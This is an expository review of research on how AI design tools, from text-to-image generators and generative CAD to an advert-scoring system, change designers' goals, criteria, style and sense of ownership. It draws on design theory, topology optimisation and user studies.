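# How AI design partners affect designers' goals, style and sense of ownership

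## Design goals and what it means for an AI to change them

Designers of buildings, products, software interfaces and games now do much of their work with programs that can propose designs as well as record them. Such a program may turn a sentence into an image, rank several floor plans, or suggest the next edit while the designer is still drawing. Much of the research on these tools concerns speed and quality. A separate question is whether the tools change designers' goals. A design goal consists of the purpose of the work, the criteria for success, and how much each criterion counts.

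*PrompTHis* (2024) describes a trial of software that charts how edits to a text prompt change the images an AI model makes from it. One participant, P3, started with a definite goal for an illustrated story. When the model failed to draw only a single character, P3 added more to the story. P3 had also noticed that the model handled Monet's style better than less popular ones, and so decided to make a picture of an apple in his style. Nobody asked P3 for either change, and P3 made both after learning what the model could and could not draw.

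Design goals can change at four levels: purpose, criteria, weight and style. A brief from *Creativity in the design process* (Dorst and Cross, 2001) illustrates them. Nine experienced industrial designers were asked to design a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train. The purpose is what the design is for, in this case disposing of passengers' rubbish. The criteria are the requirements it has to meet, such as being easy to reach from a seat and quick to empty. Weight is how much each criterion matters relative to the others. Two designers can accept the same criteria but disagree about whether to give up some convenience for a cheaper bin. Style is the look and manner of the result. P3's apple was a change of style, while the extra characters meant dropping a criterion.

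Weights are the hardest of these to observe, because people rarely state them. Five design teachers scored the nine train concepts on ergonomics, technical aspects, aesthetics, business aspects and creativity, and separately gave each an overall mark. The overall mark correlated most strongly with ergonomics (0.68) and least with creativity (0.32). These correlations are an unreliable guide to the teachers' weights, because dropping one odd design that was creative but otherwise poor raises the correlation for creativity to 0.8. Anyone who claims that an AI changed a designer's priorities faces a similar difficulty in measuring them.

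### Goal shift and unmet goal

A goal shift is a change in what the designer wants. It is easy to confuse with a disappointing result, where the designer still wants the same thing but the design falls short. *I Prompt, it Generates, we Negotiate* (2025), a study of people making illustrated stories with AI, includes an example of a disappointing result. One participant based her story on a personal memory of a black dog, but the model drew a white one. She was unhappy with it and struggled to find a prompt that would fix it. Her goal had not shifted, because she still wanted a black dog.

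Participants in that study later adapted their expectations to what the AI produced, and a person who accepts a white dog may have changed her mind or given up. One way to tell is to imagine offering her the picture she originally wanted, at no further effort. She compromised if she would take it, and her goal changed if she would still prefer the new one. P3's extra characters look at first glance like a new goal, but they are at least as likely to be a workaround for a model that cannot draw just one figure.

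Questionnaires can blur the same distinction. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), participants rated a single statement that the system had led them away from what they wanted and that the image had missed what they had aimed for. Someone whose aim changed, and who then got exactly the image she had come to want, cannot answer that properly. A separate item covered whether the system had helped them clarify what they wanted. Clarifying differs from both complaints because it fills in a goal that was vague to begin with. *ToMigo* (2026), on a system that helps people design posters through adjustable settings and clarifying questions, reports that one participant's overall intention did not change but became "more concrete and more new". "More new" fits a little awkwardly with the claim that the intention did not change. People may not be good judges of how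 much their own aims have changed, and the best evidence will come from studies that record the goal before anyone opens the tool.

### Designers revise their goals without AI

Designers were changing their goals as they worked before AI was involved. The best-known account of this is Donald Schön's *Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation*, a chapter of his 1983 book *The Reflective Practitioner*. Schön spent years observing architects, psychiatrists and other professionals at work, and the chapter follows a twenty-minute review between an architecture student, Petra, and her studio master, Quist.

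Petra is designing an elementary school for a sloping site. She has tried to fit the building to the contours and is stuck. Quist lays tracing paper over her sketches and suggests imposing a geometry on the site instead, even an arbitrary one, to see what follows. He steps three L-shaped classrooms down a drop of up to fifteen feet. This leaves intervals of about five feet, which he sees could become nooks the height of a child. Petra had treated the gallery as a mere passage, but it turns out to hold the scheme together, and Quist calls it "the major thing". He then rejects one position for the administration block because it would ruin the whole idea. The purpose is still a school, but Quist and Petra now give the gallery more weight.

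Schön describes this as a conversation with the materials of a situation. A designer makes a move, which has unintended effects, and those effects (the situation's "back-talk", in his metaphor) lead the designer to a new view of what is worth pursuing. In a 1992 talk, Schön described the cycle as seeing, moving and seeing again. Petra's case is a single session with a virtuoso, though, and the new framing came from her teacher, not from her drawings. She said it made "much more sense", but students tend to agree with a studio master who is leading the work. People were changing each other's design goals, sometimes from a position of authority, long before software could.

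Computer scientists reached a similar view by trying to automate design. Maher and Poon (1996), in *Modeling Design Exploration as Co-Evolution*, treated design as two linked searches, one through possible statements of the problem and one through possible solutions. In Maher and Tang's *Co-evolution as a computational and cognitive model of design*, the program keeps a population of requirements, P, and a population of designs, S. In one phase it derives a scoring rule from the requirements, q = f(P), then breeds and selects designs by that rule until the population settles. In the other phase it derives the rule from the designs, q′ = f(S), and breeds and selects requirements. It cannot stop after a requirements phase, because there may not yet be a design that solves the new problem. Ordinary search, by contrast, keeps the same goal from the start until it finds a solution. Poon and Maher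 (1997), in *Coevolution and Emergence in Design*, call the assumption of an unchanging problem naive.

*Abstracting and formalising the design co-evolution model* (Gero, Kannengiesser and Crilly, 2022) uses a race car to show how a solution can change a designer's goal. A designer wants a higher average speed, narrows this to faster acceleration, and thinks of a more powerful engine. Then it occurs to her that better brakes would also raise the average speed. Brakes don't improve acceleration, but they solve a different problem, how to brake later into corners, which she takes up because she already has the solution.

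Designers in the train study also changed their goals, without any AI involved. One of the nine, 26 minutes in, thought of replacing the litter bins with a hole in the floor. The designer then learned that the train's toilets were already just holes opening onto the rails, was shocked, and adopted "a new goal, namely to change this also". The judges gave the resulting concept the highest creativity score of the nine and the second-highest overall mark. Another designer expanded the assignment from a bin to a whole system, narrowed it again, and dropped an idea for building the bin into the seat because time was short. That last change resembles P3's, since a practical limit reduced the goal in both cases.

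Designers differ in how readily they do this. Kruger and Cross (2006), in *Solution driven versus problem driven design*, reanalysed the same nine sessions and classed three designers as solution driven, meaning that they spent little time defining the problem and might reframe it to suit an emerging solution. These three tended to score higher on creativity and lower on overall quality, although three people is a very small sample. An image generator supplies a finished-looking solution almost at once, so it may push other designers towards this way of working, a conjecture that could be tested.

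A change in a designer's goals is therefore not evidence of harm by itself. Showing that an AI caused the change requires a comparison with people who did the same task without one. The change also does not show whether the new goal is still the designer's own, or whether the designer feels that the finished work is theirs, a feeling psychologists call psychological ownership.

### The main kinds of tool

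In mixed-initiative design, both the person and the software can propose or make changes to a shared piece of work. Margarido, Machado and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Mixed-Initiative Co-Creativity in Game Design*, quote Carbonell's earlier definition, in which both sides contribute to a solution, "often without being asked explicitly". They do not count a generator as co-creative when the person only sets its parameters. Several common tools barely meet this standard, but software can influence a goal without taking any initiative.

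Designers use computer-aided design (CAD) software to model parts, products and buildings. In generative CAD, for example, the designer enters objectives and constraints, and the software returns candidate shapes. Interface designers worked in a similar way in the evaluation described in *Grounding GUI Design in Computational Psychology* (2026). They specified the size, prominence, grouping, position and colour of screen elements, ran an optimiser, looked at the layout, and revised their specifications if they wished. A designer's goal can change at that last step, when she restates what she wants after seeing the layout.

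Image generators such as Midjourney work from a written prompt. Interface generators such as Figma Make, Lovable, v0, Google Stitch and Claude Design turn a typed conversation into a working screen design and its code. Other generators learn from the user's choices. Margarido and colleagues describe one that shows a grid of spaceships for a video game, models the user's preferences from the ones she picks, and evolves more to match.

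In turn-taking editors, a person and software work on the same drawing. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singh, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) describes Cobbie, a robot that sketches on paper when the user hands it the pen. Its drawings are meant to change how the user thinks about the design. Lode Encoder, an editor for game levels, is more restrictive because it has no ordinary editing tools, and the designer can only paint with pieces of levels that the AI has generated. Singh and colleagues limited their review of 62 papers to artistic tasks whose end goals evolve during the work, which suggests that researchers in this field consider it normal for goals to change.

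Sentient Sketchbook, another of the game tools that Margarido and colleagues review, is a scoring tool. It displays scores for the designer's current map and for computer-generated alternatives so that she can compare them. RL Brush makes inline suggestions. It offers four small changes as the designer edits a puzzle level, and she can accept one or continue by hand.

Designers seem to want AI to surprise them while they stay in control. In the car-design workshop reported in *Inspired by AI?* (2024), every designer wanted unexpected results, but they also wanted the results to follow their reference images so that they could steer the output. The interface designers in *Beyond Automation* (2025) insisted that the designer remain the main driver of the process. The two wishes are compatible as long as the AI suggests unexpected ways to meet the brief, such as an unusual headlamp, without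 changing the brief itself, for example by proposing a different purpose for the car.

### How many designers use AI, and when

*AI Tool Adoption and Loyalty among Product, Industrial, and UX/UI Designers* (Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami, 2026) is the most recent large survey, from November 2026. Of its 337 designers, 280 (83%) had used AI in at least one phase of their latest project. The share was about 88% among product designers and among UX/UI designers, who work on screens and the experience of using them, and 74% among industrial designers. The gap was more closely associated with working on physical projects than with job title. *AI Tools Adoption across the Double Diamond Workflow* (Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami, 2026) is a companion analysis of all 443 respondents, including graphic designers, students and others. In that larger group, 79.7% had used AI in at least one phase.

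The survey divided a project into four phases: Discover (research and exploration), Define (writing a clear problem statement), Develop (generating and prototyping solutions) and Deliver (testing and finishing). Among the 337 designers, 248 used AI in Discover, 229 in Define, 179 in Develop and 146 in Deliver. About two-thirds therefore used AI while deciding what the problem was, and 217 of those 229 named ChatGPT. Researchers, however, mostly build tools for the two later phases. AI may most often affect design goals through a general chatbot used in the Define phase, and the specialised editors in the research literature are a poor guide to that use.

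These figures describe only the survey's 337 respondents, 43% of whom were in Iran. Designers shared the questionnaire through their own networks, and people answered it between August 2025 and February 2026. It listed ChatGPT as a tick-box option in Define, which probably raised ChatGPT's count. The survey did not measure whether anyone's goal changed.

Experiments on speed cannot fill that gap. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), Stewart, Anise and colleagues, all at the software company Figma, randomly assigned 50 product designers and 50 product managers to edit a social media app with or without Figma Make. Among completed tasks, those with the tool finished about 20% faster on average, though designers showed a clear gain only on the hardest of the three tasks, building a pop-out comment panel. Every task came with a picture of the correct result, and the moderator stopped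 the clock only once the participant's design matched it, so a designer who came to prefer a different comment panel and built that instead would not have completed the task.

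## How CAD automation turns aims into numbers

Figma's researchers set the goal of each task in advance, but in generative CAD the designer sets it, in a form that software can calculate with. An engineer who draws a bracket by hand can start with half-formed aims and settle them as the shape develops. If she uses a generative design program, she has to state her aims before she sees any designs, mostly as numbers, and any aim she can't state this way has no effect on the search. Muelaner argues in *Generative Design in Aerospace and Automotive Structures* that engineering teams must change their mindset from designing products to specifying requirements.

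There is less evidence than one might expect for the worry that aims which are easy to convert into numbers, such as mass, will crowd out aims that aren't, such as looks. The most relevant experiment partly suggests the opposite.

### One run, step by step

In *Generative Design*, Saadi and Yang derived the usual procedure from interviews with six designers who use commercial programs. In *Exploring Challenges and Opportunities to Support Designers in Learning to Co-create*, Gmeiner, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked designers who were new to such software to design a mounting bracket for a ship's engine, which will serve as an example here.

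The designer first specifies the loads, meaning where forces act on the bracket, in what direction and how hard. She then marks the features that every candidate must include, such as the metal around the bolt holes, and the spaces that must stay empty so that a bolt or a screwdriver can get in. Designers call these spaces obstacle geometry or keep-out zones. Next she chooses materials, manufacturing methods and a safety factor, which is how many times the expected load the part should survive. She also sets an objective, typically the lowest mass or the greatest stiffness. In architecture it might be the least carbon emitted in making the building's materials.

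The solver then runs, sometimes for hours, and returns a set of candidates. The designer checks them for anything odd, compares their performance on a graph, and may test a few in a separate stress simulation or build a prototype. If nothing satisfies her, she changes the inputs and runs the solver again. One of the six designers went through 37 rounds. The designer then selects a candidate and cleans it up by hand, smoothing surfaces or thickening a part that looks too thin.

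Many of the inputs are estimates. One interviewee got an upward force from a quick calculation with F = ma. Another estimated that a stronger product would add three or four pounds, so entered four to five. A third wanted a part that would survive being shaken and thrown off a building, but the program accepted only static loads, so the designer could only approximate those conditions with six separate loads at every hole.

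Designers also learn from the results. One saw an early result and realised that the setup had left out some of the forces. Another found that a single minimum thickness determined the whole design, because it stopped the optimiser from finding anything lighter. This resembles the back-talk that Schön described, except that these designers had to respond by changing a number, while Quist could respond to a sketch by moving a classroom.

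### The problem the solver works on

A method called topology optimisation lies behind many of these programs. It decides where in a permitted space to put material and where to leave a gap. Fusion 360's Generative Design, the commercial program in several of the studies below, combines topology optimisation with genetic algorithms, which breed new candidates from the better existing ones. The standard textbook problem, for a space divided into n small elements, is:

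minimise c(ρ) = fᵀu

subject to K(ρ)u = f

and v₁ρ₁ + v₂ρ₂ + … + vₙρₙ ≤ V

with ρₘᵢₙ ≤ ρₑ ≤ 1 for every element e.

The list ρ (rho) contains the density of each element, where 1 means solid material and a value close to 0 means a gap. The lower limit ρₘᵢₙ is a tiny positive number that keeps the equations solvable. The list f contains the forces on the part, and u contains the distances that its points move under those forces. The stiffness matrix K(ρ) links the two and depends on the material, the supports and the current densities. The equilibrium condition K(ρ)u = f means that the part deforms until its internal resistance balances the loads. The volume of element e is vₑ, and V is the most material the designer will allow.

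The solver minimises the compliance, c, which is low when the part is stiff. The expression fᵀu multiplies each force by how far the point where it acts moves in the direction of the force, then adds up the results. If a single force of 1,000 newtons moves its point by 2 millimetres, the compliance is 1,000 × 0.002 = 2 joules. A stiffer bracket that moves only 1 millimetre under the same force has a compliance of 1 joule, so it is the better design by this measure.

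Real brackets cannot be half solid, so programs commonly discourage intermediate densities by setting K(ρ) equal to the sum of ρₑ³Kₑ over all elements, where Kₑ is the stiffness of element e when it is solid. At a density of 0.5, an element uses half the material but supplies only an eighth of the stiffness, which is a poor bargain. The solver typically begins with an even spread of material and calculates how the compliance would respond to a little more of it in each element:

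∂c/∂ρₑ = −3ρₑ²uₑᵀKₑuₑ

Here uₑ is the movement of element e's corners. The result is a large negative number where the material is heavily strained and close to zero where it is lightly strained. The solver moves material from the lightly strained elements to the heavily strained ones, keeps the total within V, and repeats until the pattern settles.

The problem includes all of the designer's inputs. The loads are f, the chosen material sets Kₑ, and densities are fixed at 1 in protected regions and near 0 in forbidden ones. Commercial programs can also minimise mass subject to a limit on strength. No term represents looks, or whether a passenger would trust the part to hold. Unless someone adds a term for beauty, the solver will therefore favour the smallest gain in stiffness over any loss of beauty. Programs that score finished designs have their own difficulties.

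### Two brackets

In an invented example, a designer is choosing between two brackets that are both strong enough. Bracket A weighs 300 grams, and she rates its looks 4 out of 10. Bracket B weighs 330 grams, and she rates its looks 9. She would accept 10 extra grams for each extra point, so she would accept 50 for B's five extra points. B is only 30 grams heavier, so she prefers it. A program whose only objective is to minimise mass would return A, because that objective leaves out looks.

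We can write her preference as an adjusted mass, m − wa, where m is the mass in grams, a is the score for looks, and w is the number of grams she would add to gain one point. She prefers the bracket with the lower adjusted mass. The table shows her starting position and two ways it could change.

| The designer's position | Bracket A | Bracket B | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start: w = 10, looks 4 and 9 | 300 − 40 = 260 | 330 − 90 = 240 | B |
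| She cares less about looks: w = 4 | 300 − 16 = 284 | 330 − 36 = 294 | A |
| She comes to like A's look: w = 10, looks 8 and 9 | 300 − 80 = 220 | 330 − 90 = 240 | A |

If the program returns A and she accepts it because the deadline is near, she is still in the top row. Her goal is unmet, since she would still take B if a colleague offered it ready-made. If she never learns that B exists, she won't know her goal is unmet. In the other two rows she would turn B down, which means her goal has shifted.

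When w falls below 6 in the table, the designer has changed the relative weight of her criteria, perhaps after an afternoon of watching a mass figure go down. When A's score rises above 6, her taste has changed but her weights are the same. All three designers look alike to an observer because each sends bracket A to the workshop.

A record of what she typed would not show whether her goal had changed either. She might raise the safety factor because she has become more worried about failure, or because she wants a bulkier bracket and has no other way to ask for one. The 37 rounds of inputs in the interview study could all be attempts at the same goal.

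### What designers do about looks

In a second paper on the same six people, *Observations on the Implications of Generative Design Tools on Design Process*, Saadi and Yang (2023) report that the programs typically gave designers no direct way to enter an aesthetic requirement. All six considered looks anyway. They were two industrial designers, two mechanical engineers and two architectural designers, and their products ranged from small brackets to large buildings.

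The software was only partly responsible for keeping appearance out of the stated objectives. One designer explained that appearance counted only unofficially, because managers, experts and clients expected a geometry that just fitted the constraints. Clients said little about appearance when they viewed the design on a screen, but became sensitive to it once they saw the finished object. A firm like this would probably leave appearance out of its written requirements whatever software it used.

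The designers found several ways round the missing input. Some supplied a starting shape so that the solver stayed close to an outline they liked. Others adjusted the load cases, placed obstacles to steer the material, or reworked the result by hand afterwards. One described playing with the parameters within a "safe zone" where the part would still meet its constraints. Designers could also choose among the results by appearance, which the program had no way to represent. One passed over a result that looked like bad machining, though it would have saved a lot of weight, and chose another that looked "really cool".

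Appearance and performance were not always separate aims. One designer gave parts sharper edges and squarer sections because people assumed such parts were stronger, even when they weren't. Another didn't mind a visually noisy part because a cover would hide it.

Some designers wanted the bone-like, branching look that generative design often produces. This preference bears on whether the tool shifts designers' goals. One designer cut a generated result in half, mirrored it to make it symmetrical, and fed it back in as a starting shape to exaggerate its features. The more complex version "felt right" to this designer. Another spent a long time tuning parameters to make a part look generatively designed, because the team wanted to show off its new technology.

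These designers may have come to like what the solver tends to produce, as in the third row of the table. We can't tell from the interviews, because nobody recorded what the designers liked before they used the software, and people who already enjoy organic shapes may be more likely to take it up. The wish to show off new technology also seems to have come from the team's plans for its product, and the unusual look was a way to do that.

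One interviewee came closer to the worry about numbers, saying it was easy to "lose track of community" when thinking about optimisation and its technical parts. The shape that performed best for one location was hard to build, and people who saw it found it narrow and said they would be scared to use it. But the designer had noticed the problem and was arguing for an evaluation that took account of people's experience, so the original aim had survived.

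Numerical requirements also leave designers more room than the formula suggests. General Electric ran an open challenge to redesign a jet engine bracket and gave all designers the same initial geometry, objectives and constraints. According to Saadi and Yang, they produced more than 700 diverse designs, many with the help of optimisation tools.

A generative program may make it easier to revise a goal. In ordinary CAD, a late change of requirements can mean going back a long way to rebuild the model, and one interviewee admitted that designers sometimes know what they need to do but don't want to spend the time. Once a generative run is set up, a new requirement may need only a new number and another run. This helps only with changes that the program can represent, such as a heavier load, and not with a client's late request that the bracket look friendly.

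### An experiment with and without the tool

Six interviews can't show how the tool changed the outcome, so Saadi, Chong and Yang (2024) ran a laboratory experiment, reported in *The effect of targeting both quantitative and qualitative objectives*. In it, 34 participants completed a design task with a generative tool and without one, with the same quantitative and qualitative objectives in both conditions.

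*User-centered Design Using AI*, an MIT D-Lab project page that appears to describe this experiment, reports that participants designed a café canopy by moving sliders that controlled features such as its length, curvature and number of supports. They had two numerical aims, to improve the shaded area and the weight, and one qualitative aim, to suit the café owner's taste. They had to infer that taste from pictures of vases the owner liked or disliked, on the assumption that a person who likes curved vases will like curved canopies. For the first half-hour, participants relied on their own judgement, though the screen showed them how their canopy performed. For the second half-hour, they also had an optimiser that explored 100 possible canopies and presented the 20 best for shade, weight or a mixture of the two. They picked their top three designs from each round.

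In *Generative Design Tools*, the doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, Saadi (2024) reports that canopies designed without the tool had statistically higher quantitative performance. She calls this result counterintuitive. The designs made with the tool were more aesthetically diverse and covered a larger part of the range of possible trade-offs. One would expect the opposite on both performance and diversity if the tool had led designers to focus on what it optimises. Participants said they could concentrate on the qualitative objectives because they had delegated the quantitative one to the tool.

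This is evidence against the idea that automation simply makes designers focus on numbers. Participants who had to raise the shade figure themselves, slider by slider, may have given it more attention than those who had software to do it. People who believe the numbers are taken care of are free to think about the café owner. If this explanation is right, the tool's most important effect was to shift people's effort towards the aim the software could not represent.

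The lower performance may also be due to a weak optimiser. One hundred canopies is a small search, and a person with half an hour and a set of sliders might beat it. Participants who trusted the optimiser would then get worse results even if their priorities hadn't changed. Practice is a less likely explanation. If everyone worked without the tool first, as the project page describes, practice should have improved results in the round with it, although tiredness could have worsened them.

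A more diverse set of canopies does not necessarily match the owner's taste better, and people may have produced that diversity just by starting from 20 different suggestions. The researchers also assigned both objectives instead of studying participants' own goals, so participants could change the balance between shade and style but had no reason to ask whether the café needed a canopy.

The brief differed from practice most in naming the owner's taste as an objective. The designers interviewed pursued looks on the side, while their managers asked only about performance. Delegating the numbers frees attention for aims the designer already has in mind, but it is much less clear that it helps with an aim nobody has mentioned. A version of the capture story could still be true when looks go unmentioned, and testing it would take a brief that leaves them out.

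### Trouble with stating the goal

All of this assumes that the designer can correctly tell the program her aims in numbers. In a 2023 study, Gmeiner and colleagues found that designers often can't. Seven designers worked on the ship engine bracket in Fusion 360, and seven designed a bicycle bottle holder with SimuLearn, a research program for materials that change shape when heated. One man did both tasks. All had at least two years' experience with CAD but none with the AI tool they were using.

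The bracket was a standard kind of engineering exercise, and nobody complained that it was too hard. Only one of the seven, a 19-year-old student of architecture and mathematics, produced a bracket that met both the structural and the shape requirements. Two men with more than 30 years in industry met neither, which suggests that knowing what a good bracket needs is a different skill from entering those needs into the program.

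About half the designers made basic mistakes converting loads into the unit the software expected. Many also assumed that a load applied to several bolt holes would be divided among them, but the program applied the full load to each hole. One designer wondered aloud whether his 12,000 would be applied to each of three places or split between them, and hoped it would be split. If he meant 12,000 in total, the solver was designing for 36,000. Brackets came out stronger and bulkier than necessary. In terms of the formula, f was wrong, so the solver found a good solution to a problem the designer hadn't intended.

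Default settings also introduced aims that the designer hadn't chosen. One of the two veterans reached a page about milling, admitted that he wasn't "really a tooling guy", and accepted the values already there. Gmeiner and colleagues observed that designers often relied on defaults and then had trouble tracing a setting's effect in the finished shape. The people who choose the defaults therefore have some influence over the criteria a design has to meet, even though the designer never formed a view on them.

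The designers still wanted a light, strong bracket that they could bolt on, so none of this amounts to a goal shift. Some did lower their standards when they saw the results. In a follow-up session, one designer called a bracket with too little room for the bolts "goofy-looking" and said he would never design it like that, but that he had no problem with it because the program had given it to him. He would surely still have preferred a bracket that the bolts fitted. Another was reluctant to alter a generated shape because he knew the software had optimised it for his loads. His deference is understandable, but it was justified only if the loads were right, and the bracket he submitted met neither requirement.

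The only designer who succeeded with the bracket was also among the software's critics. The software kept adding material where he didn't want it, so he devised ways to block it with obstacle shapes, and he complained that he was "making things to satisfy the software". He was satisfied with his bracket, which met the brief. He kept his goal but lost some control over how he worked, which a study that measured only his satisfaction with the result would have missed.

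In the bottle holder task, a designer found that her first sketches were impossible with the tool and the material. She then tested extreme shapes, took screenshots of the results, and worked out what was achievable before designing further. P3 did something similar after finding that an image generator handled Monet well. The designer's sketches changed because she had learned about a real limit, though part of that limit came from the material and would have existed without AI.

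Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*, tried to help people think through the bracket before and during the run. Twenty mechanical designers took part, some without support. The others heard a voice they took for an AI agent, although a person was typing its messages. One version only asked questions, such as why the system might have generated the shapes it did. Another suggested planning documents and a sketch of the forces. In a third, experts from Autodesk, which makes Fusion 360, gave whatever help they liked short of telling the designer what to do.

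Designers with support produced more feasible brackets. Questions helped less when a designer had already settled on a wrong assumption, and support sometimes led to more overreliance. The study had 20 people spread over four conditions, so the comparison between the kinds of support is only suggestive. The researchers scored each bracket out of five, with a point each for structural soundness, correct loads, reasonable mass, room for the fasteners and acceptable size. They also coded whether each message led the designer to consider a new aspect of the task. This second measure is close to what a study of goals needs, since a designer who starts thinking about bolt clearance has gained a criterion. However, it doesn't show whether she wanted the bracket to meet that criterion all along.

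The same paper cites an earlier comparison that points to a different risk. Designers who modelled shapes directly made more unexpected discoveries than those using a parametric program, where adjustable values control the geometry. The parametric group worked from the top down and changed their goals less often. So numerical tools may discourage designers from changing goals that they should change. A designer who has spent an hour entering constraints has a reason to keep them, even if changing one would take a few seconds. This could cancel out the flexibility that Saadi and Yang's interviewees liked.

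AI advice can also lower performance when the numerical goal is clear. Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021), in *A Cautionary Tale about the Impact of AI on Human Design Teams*, studied engineering teams whose problem changed abruptly partway through. According to Saadi and Yang's summary, AI suggestions improved the performance of teams that started out weak but worsened that of strong teams. Possible reasons were the mental effort of evaluating the suggestions and mistakes in interpreting them. The experiment measured performance, so it doesn't show that anyone's aims changed. A worse result with AI need not mean that the AI has changed people's priorities, and the same caution applies to the canopy experiment.

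### Goals stated in words

Newer tools let the designer describe the object in ordinary language, so she doesn't have to turn every aim into a number. *3DALL-E* (Liu, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2023) added an early version of this to Fusion 360. The designer types what she wants to make, and the language model GPT-3 suggests related designs, styles and parts. She combines some of these into a prompt, and the image generator DALL-E returns pictures she can use as inspiration while modelling the object herself.

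Thirteen designers each spent half an hour editing an existing model and half an hour creating a new one of their choice. Across the two tasks, the tool supplied 63.61% of the keywords in their prompts. It also highlighted the suggestions that best matched the model on screen, and participants often picked the most strongly highlighted one. The high share of suggested keywords is weak evidence that the designers also took their goals from the tool. One participant said the suggestions offered ideas he or she "wouldn't have found the words for", which could mean that the tool suggested a new goal or supplied the words for an existing one.

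The case of P9, a mechanical engineering student, is clearer. P9 set out to make a prosthetic hand and asked for a model of a robotic hand with two fingers. P9 then used text prompts to change direction several times, and the paper lists the final object as mittens. This change of purpose is larger than any change in the Fusion 360 bracket studies. However, nobody had assigned the prosthetic hand, so P9 was free to drop it. Half an hour is also very little time to model a hand, and a student without AI might have given up just as quickly.

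Liu and colleagues deliberately had the tool suggest words about geometry and leave out materials and abstract goals such as function. A person designing a chair might therefore see the names of famous chairs, but nothing that prompted them to consider who would sit in it. Some suggestions had a modest, useful influence. For example, a participant making a screwdriver began to consider hexagonal handles and grooved grips.

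After each task, participants rated how successful they had been at accomplishing what they set out to do. Ten of the 13 answered positively for the new model and six for the edited one. Six disagreed that they had control over the images with the edited model. Someone in P9's position could have answered the success question about either the hand or the mittens.

DALL-E produced pictures for designers to work from, while text-to-CAD programs turn a written description into a CAD model. Few studies of these programs appear to measure designers' goals. Mallis, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests* that surprisingly little work has been done on evaluating the programs at all. They use software tests to check whether a model has the geometry and topology that the prompt requires. When they also used the tests to guide generation, simple methods outperformed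 existing ones. The user describes the aim in words, but the software works through a list of passes and failures, so the aim is still turned into something that can be counted.

*Text2CAD-Bench* (2026), a set of 600 test examples, separates geometric precision from understanding of design intent. GPT-5.2 was the most precise model on the three levels of geometric difficulty and scored lowest on the fourth, which tested practical applications. MiniMax had the highest scores for design quality there even though 81% of its output was invalid. These models date from before May 2026 and the rankings will have changed, but the gap is a reason not to read precision as a sign that a program has grasped what the designer is after. ("Design intent" can itself mislead, because in CAD it often means how a model should behave when someone alters it, as *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent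 in Parametric CAD* (2025) explains.)

Some papers did involve people. *Learning Hierarchical and Geometry-Aware Graph Representations for Text-to-CAD* (2026) had 40 volunteers with CAD experience each judge 50 examples on how well the shape matched the instruction and whether it was geometrically plausible. The volunteers weren't trying to design these objects, so they had no goals of their own that could change. *PR-CAD* (2026) describes a system that generates models and refines them step by step. Experts rated its usability at 93 out of 100 and novices at 81, but a tool that subtly changed what users wanted to make could score just as high.

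Two other studies looked more directly at the designer. *From Metrics to Meaning* (2024) examines how an algorithm's recommendations affect people, whereas most earlier research, according to the paper, examined how people affect the algorithm. Its task was to design a virtual car that travels as far as possible in a fixed time, so the criterion for success was set before anyone started. *FeedQUAC* (2025) tested AI-generated commentary with eight experienced Fusion 360 designers. Seven of them had already used generative AI in their design process, six mainly for ideas or brainstorming, when goals are still loose.

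Researchers could add a test based on the bracket example to any of these studies. They would show each participant several pairs like A and B before the first prompt, ask which bracket she would rather have, and repeat the questions with the same pairs after the last prompt. Her choices would give a rough value for w at both points, and asking her to score each bracket for looks would show whether her taste had also changed. A second group would do the same task in ordinary CAD for comparison.

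## How AI scores compete with a designer's own criteria

In generative CAD, the designer chooses the objectives that she enters. Scoring software leaves the designing to her and scores the result using a rule that somebody else chose. It proposes nothing, but it can influence what she makes because she usually sees the score while she can still change the work. After a few rounds of submitting a draft and revising it, she will probably have kept the changes that raised the score and undone those that lowered it. The score is then her working target, even if she never decided that it should be.

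How much a designer gives up by following the score depends on whether she tries to maximise it or only to reach a minimum. Suppose she has three versions of a banner advert: a calm one, a bold one and a crowded one. She rates their looks 9, 8 and 4 out of 10, and the software scores them 66, 71 and 85. If she maximises the score, she submits the crowded one. If she only has to beat an existing advert that scored 70, she can submit the bold one and lose one point for looks. Her taste still decides among the versions that pass, but if the score to beat rises to 75, only the crowded one passes.

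### Four years with AdScoreAI

The fullest account of designers working this way comes from a Japanese company that makes online adverts. In *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 of its graphic designers about a scoring program, which the paper calls AdScoreAI. The company had used the program for more than four years and required its designers to use it. The researchers also spoke to three managers, but only for background on how the system worked.

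Designers there typically finish about nine adverts a day, spending around 50 minutes on each. They upload several candidates to a web page. The model combines each candidate with details of where the advert will run and who will see it, then predicts its performance as a single number. The prediction draws on measures such as the click-through rate, the share of viewers who click. By 2024 the developers had trained the model on about 100,000 adverts.

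The page also displays the score of the project's benchmark, the best-performing advert currently running. Designers call a score above the benchmark's a "win" and one below it a "loss", and they must keep revising a losing advert until it wins. Normally no other designer looks at the work before it goes to the sales department. The score needed to win probably rises over time. Every new advert has to outscore the benchmark, so if it becomes the best performer, the next advert needs a higher score, unless the developers have changed the model in the meantime.

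Some designers said the system had completely reversed how they thought. They used to picture the finished advert and work backwards from it. Now they "start without imagining the goal", as one designer (P11) put it, then make variants at each step, compare the scores and build on the better one. Another designer (P12) was confused at first because the AI gave higher scores to a completely different direction from the one P12 wanted to take. A third used to choose images by personal preference and came to feel that this defeated the purpose of using the AI.

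The reversal also changes how a designer judges drafts. If she pictures the finished advert before she starts, she can compare each draft with that picture. Without it, she has much less of her own to weigh against the score. The advert's purpose is the same, but she no longer decides its style in advance.

Many of the designers coped by using the score to judge effectiveness and their own eye to judge aesthetics. P6 gave a good argument for relying on the score: a woman in her twenties who is making adverts for men in their sixties has little reason to trust her own taste, and may have no man of that age to ask. The score was also convenient when the sales team asked about a choice of image, because designers could answer that the image had scored highest. But designers who never have to explain their intentions have less reason to work out what they are. P12 worried that the AI was doing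 part of the thinking that designers should do.

Designers find it harder to work with both the AI's score and their own criteria when the two conflict. P7 found it frustrating that a high-scoring design might be effective but not look good. Ten of the 12 participants complained about spending time on small adjustments to get a win, and P12 admitted to using "non-essential strategies" when time was short.

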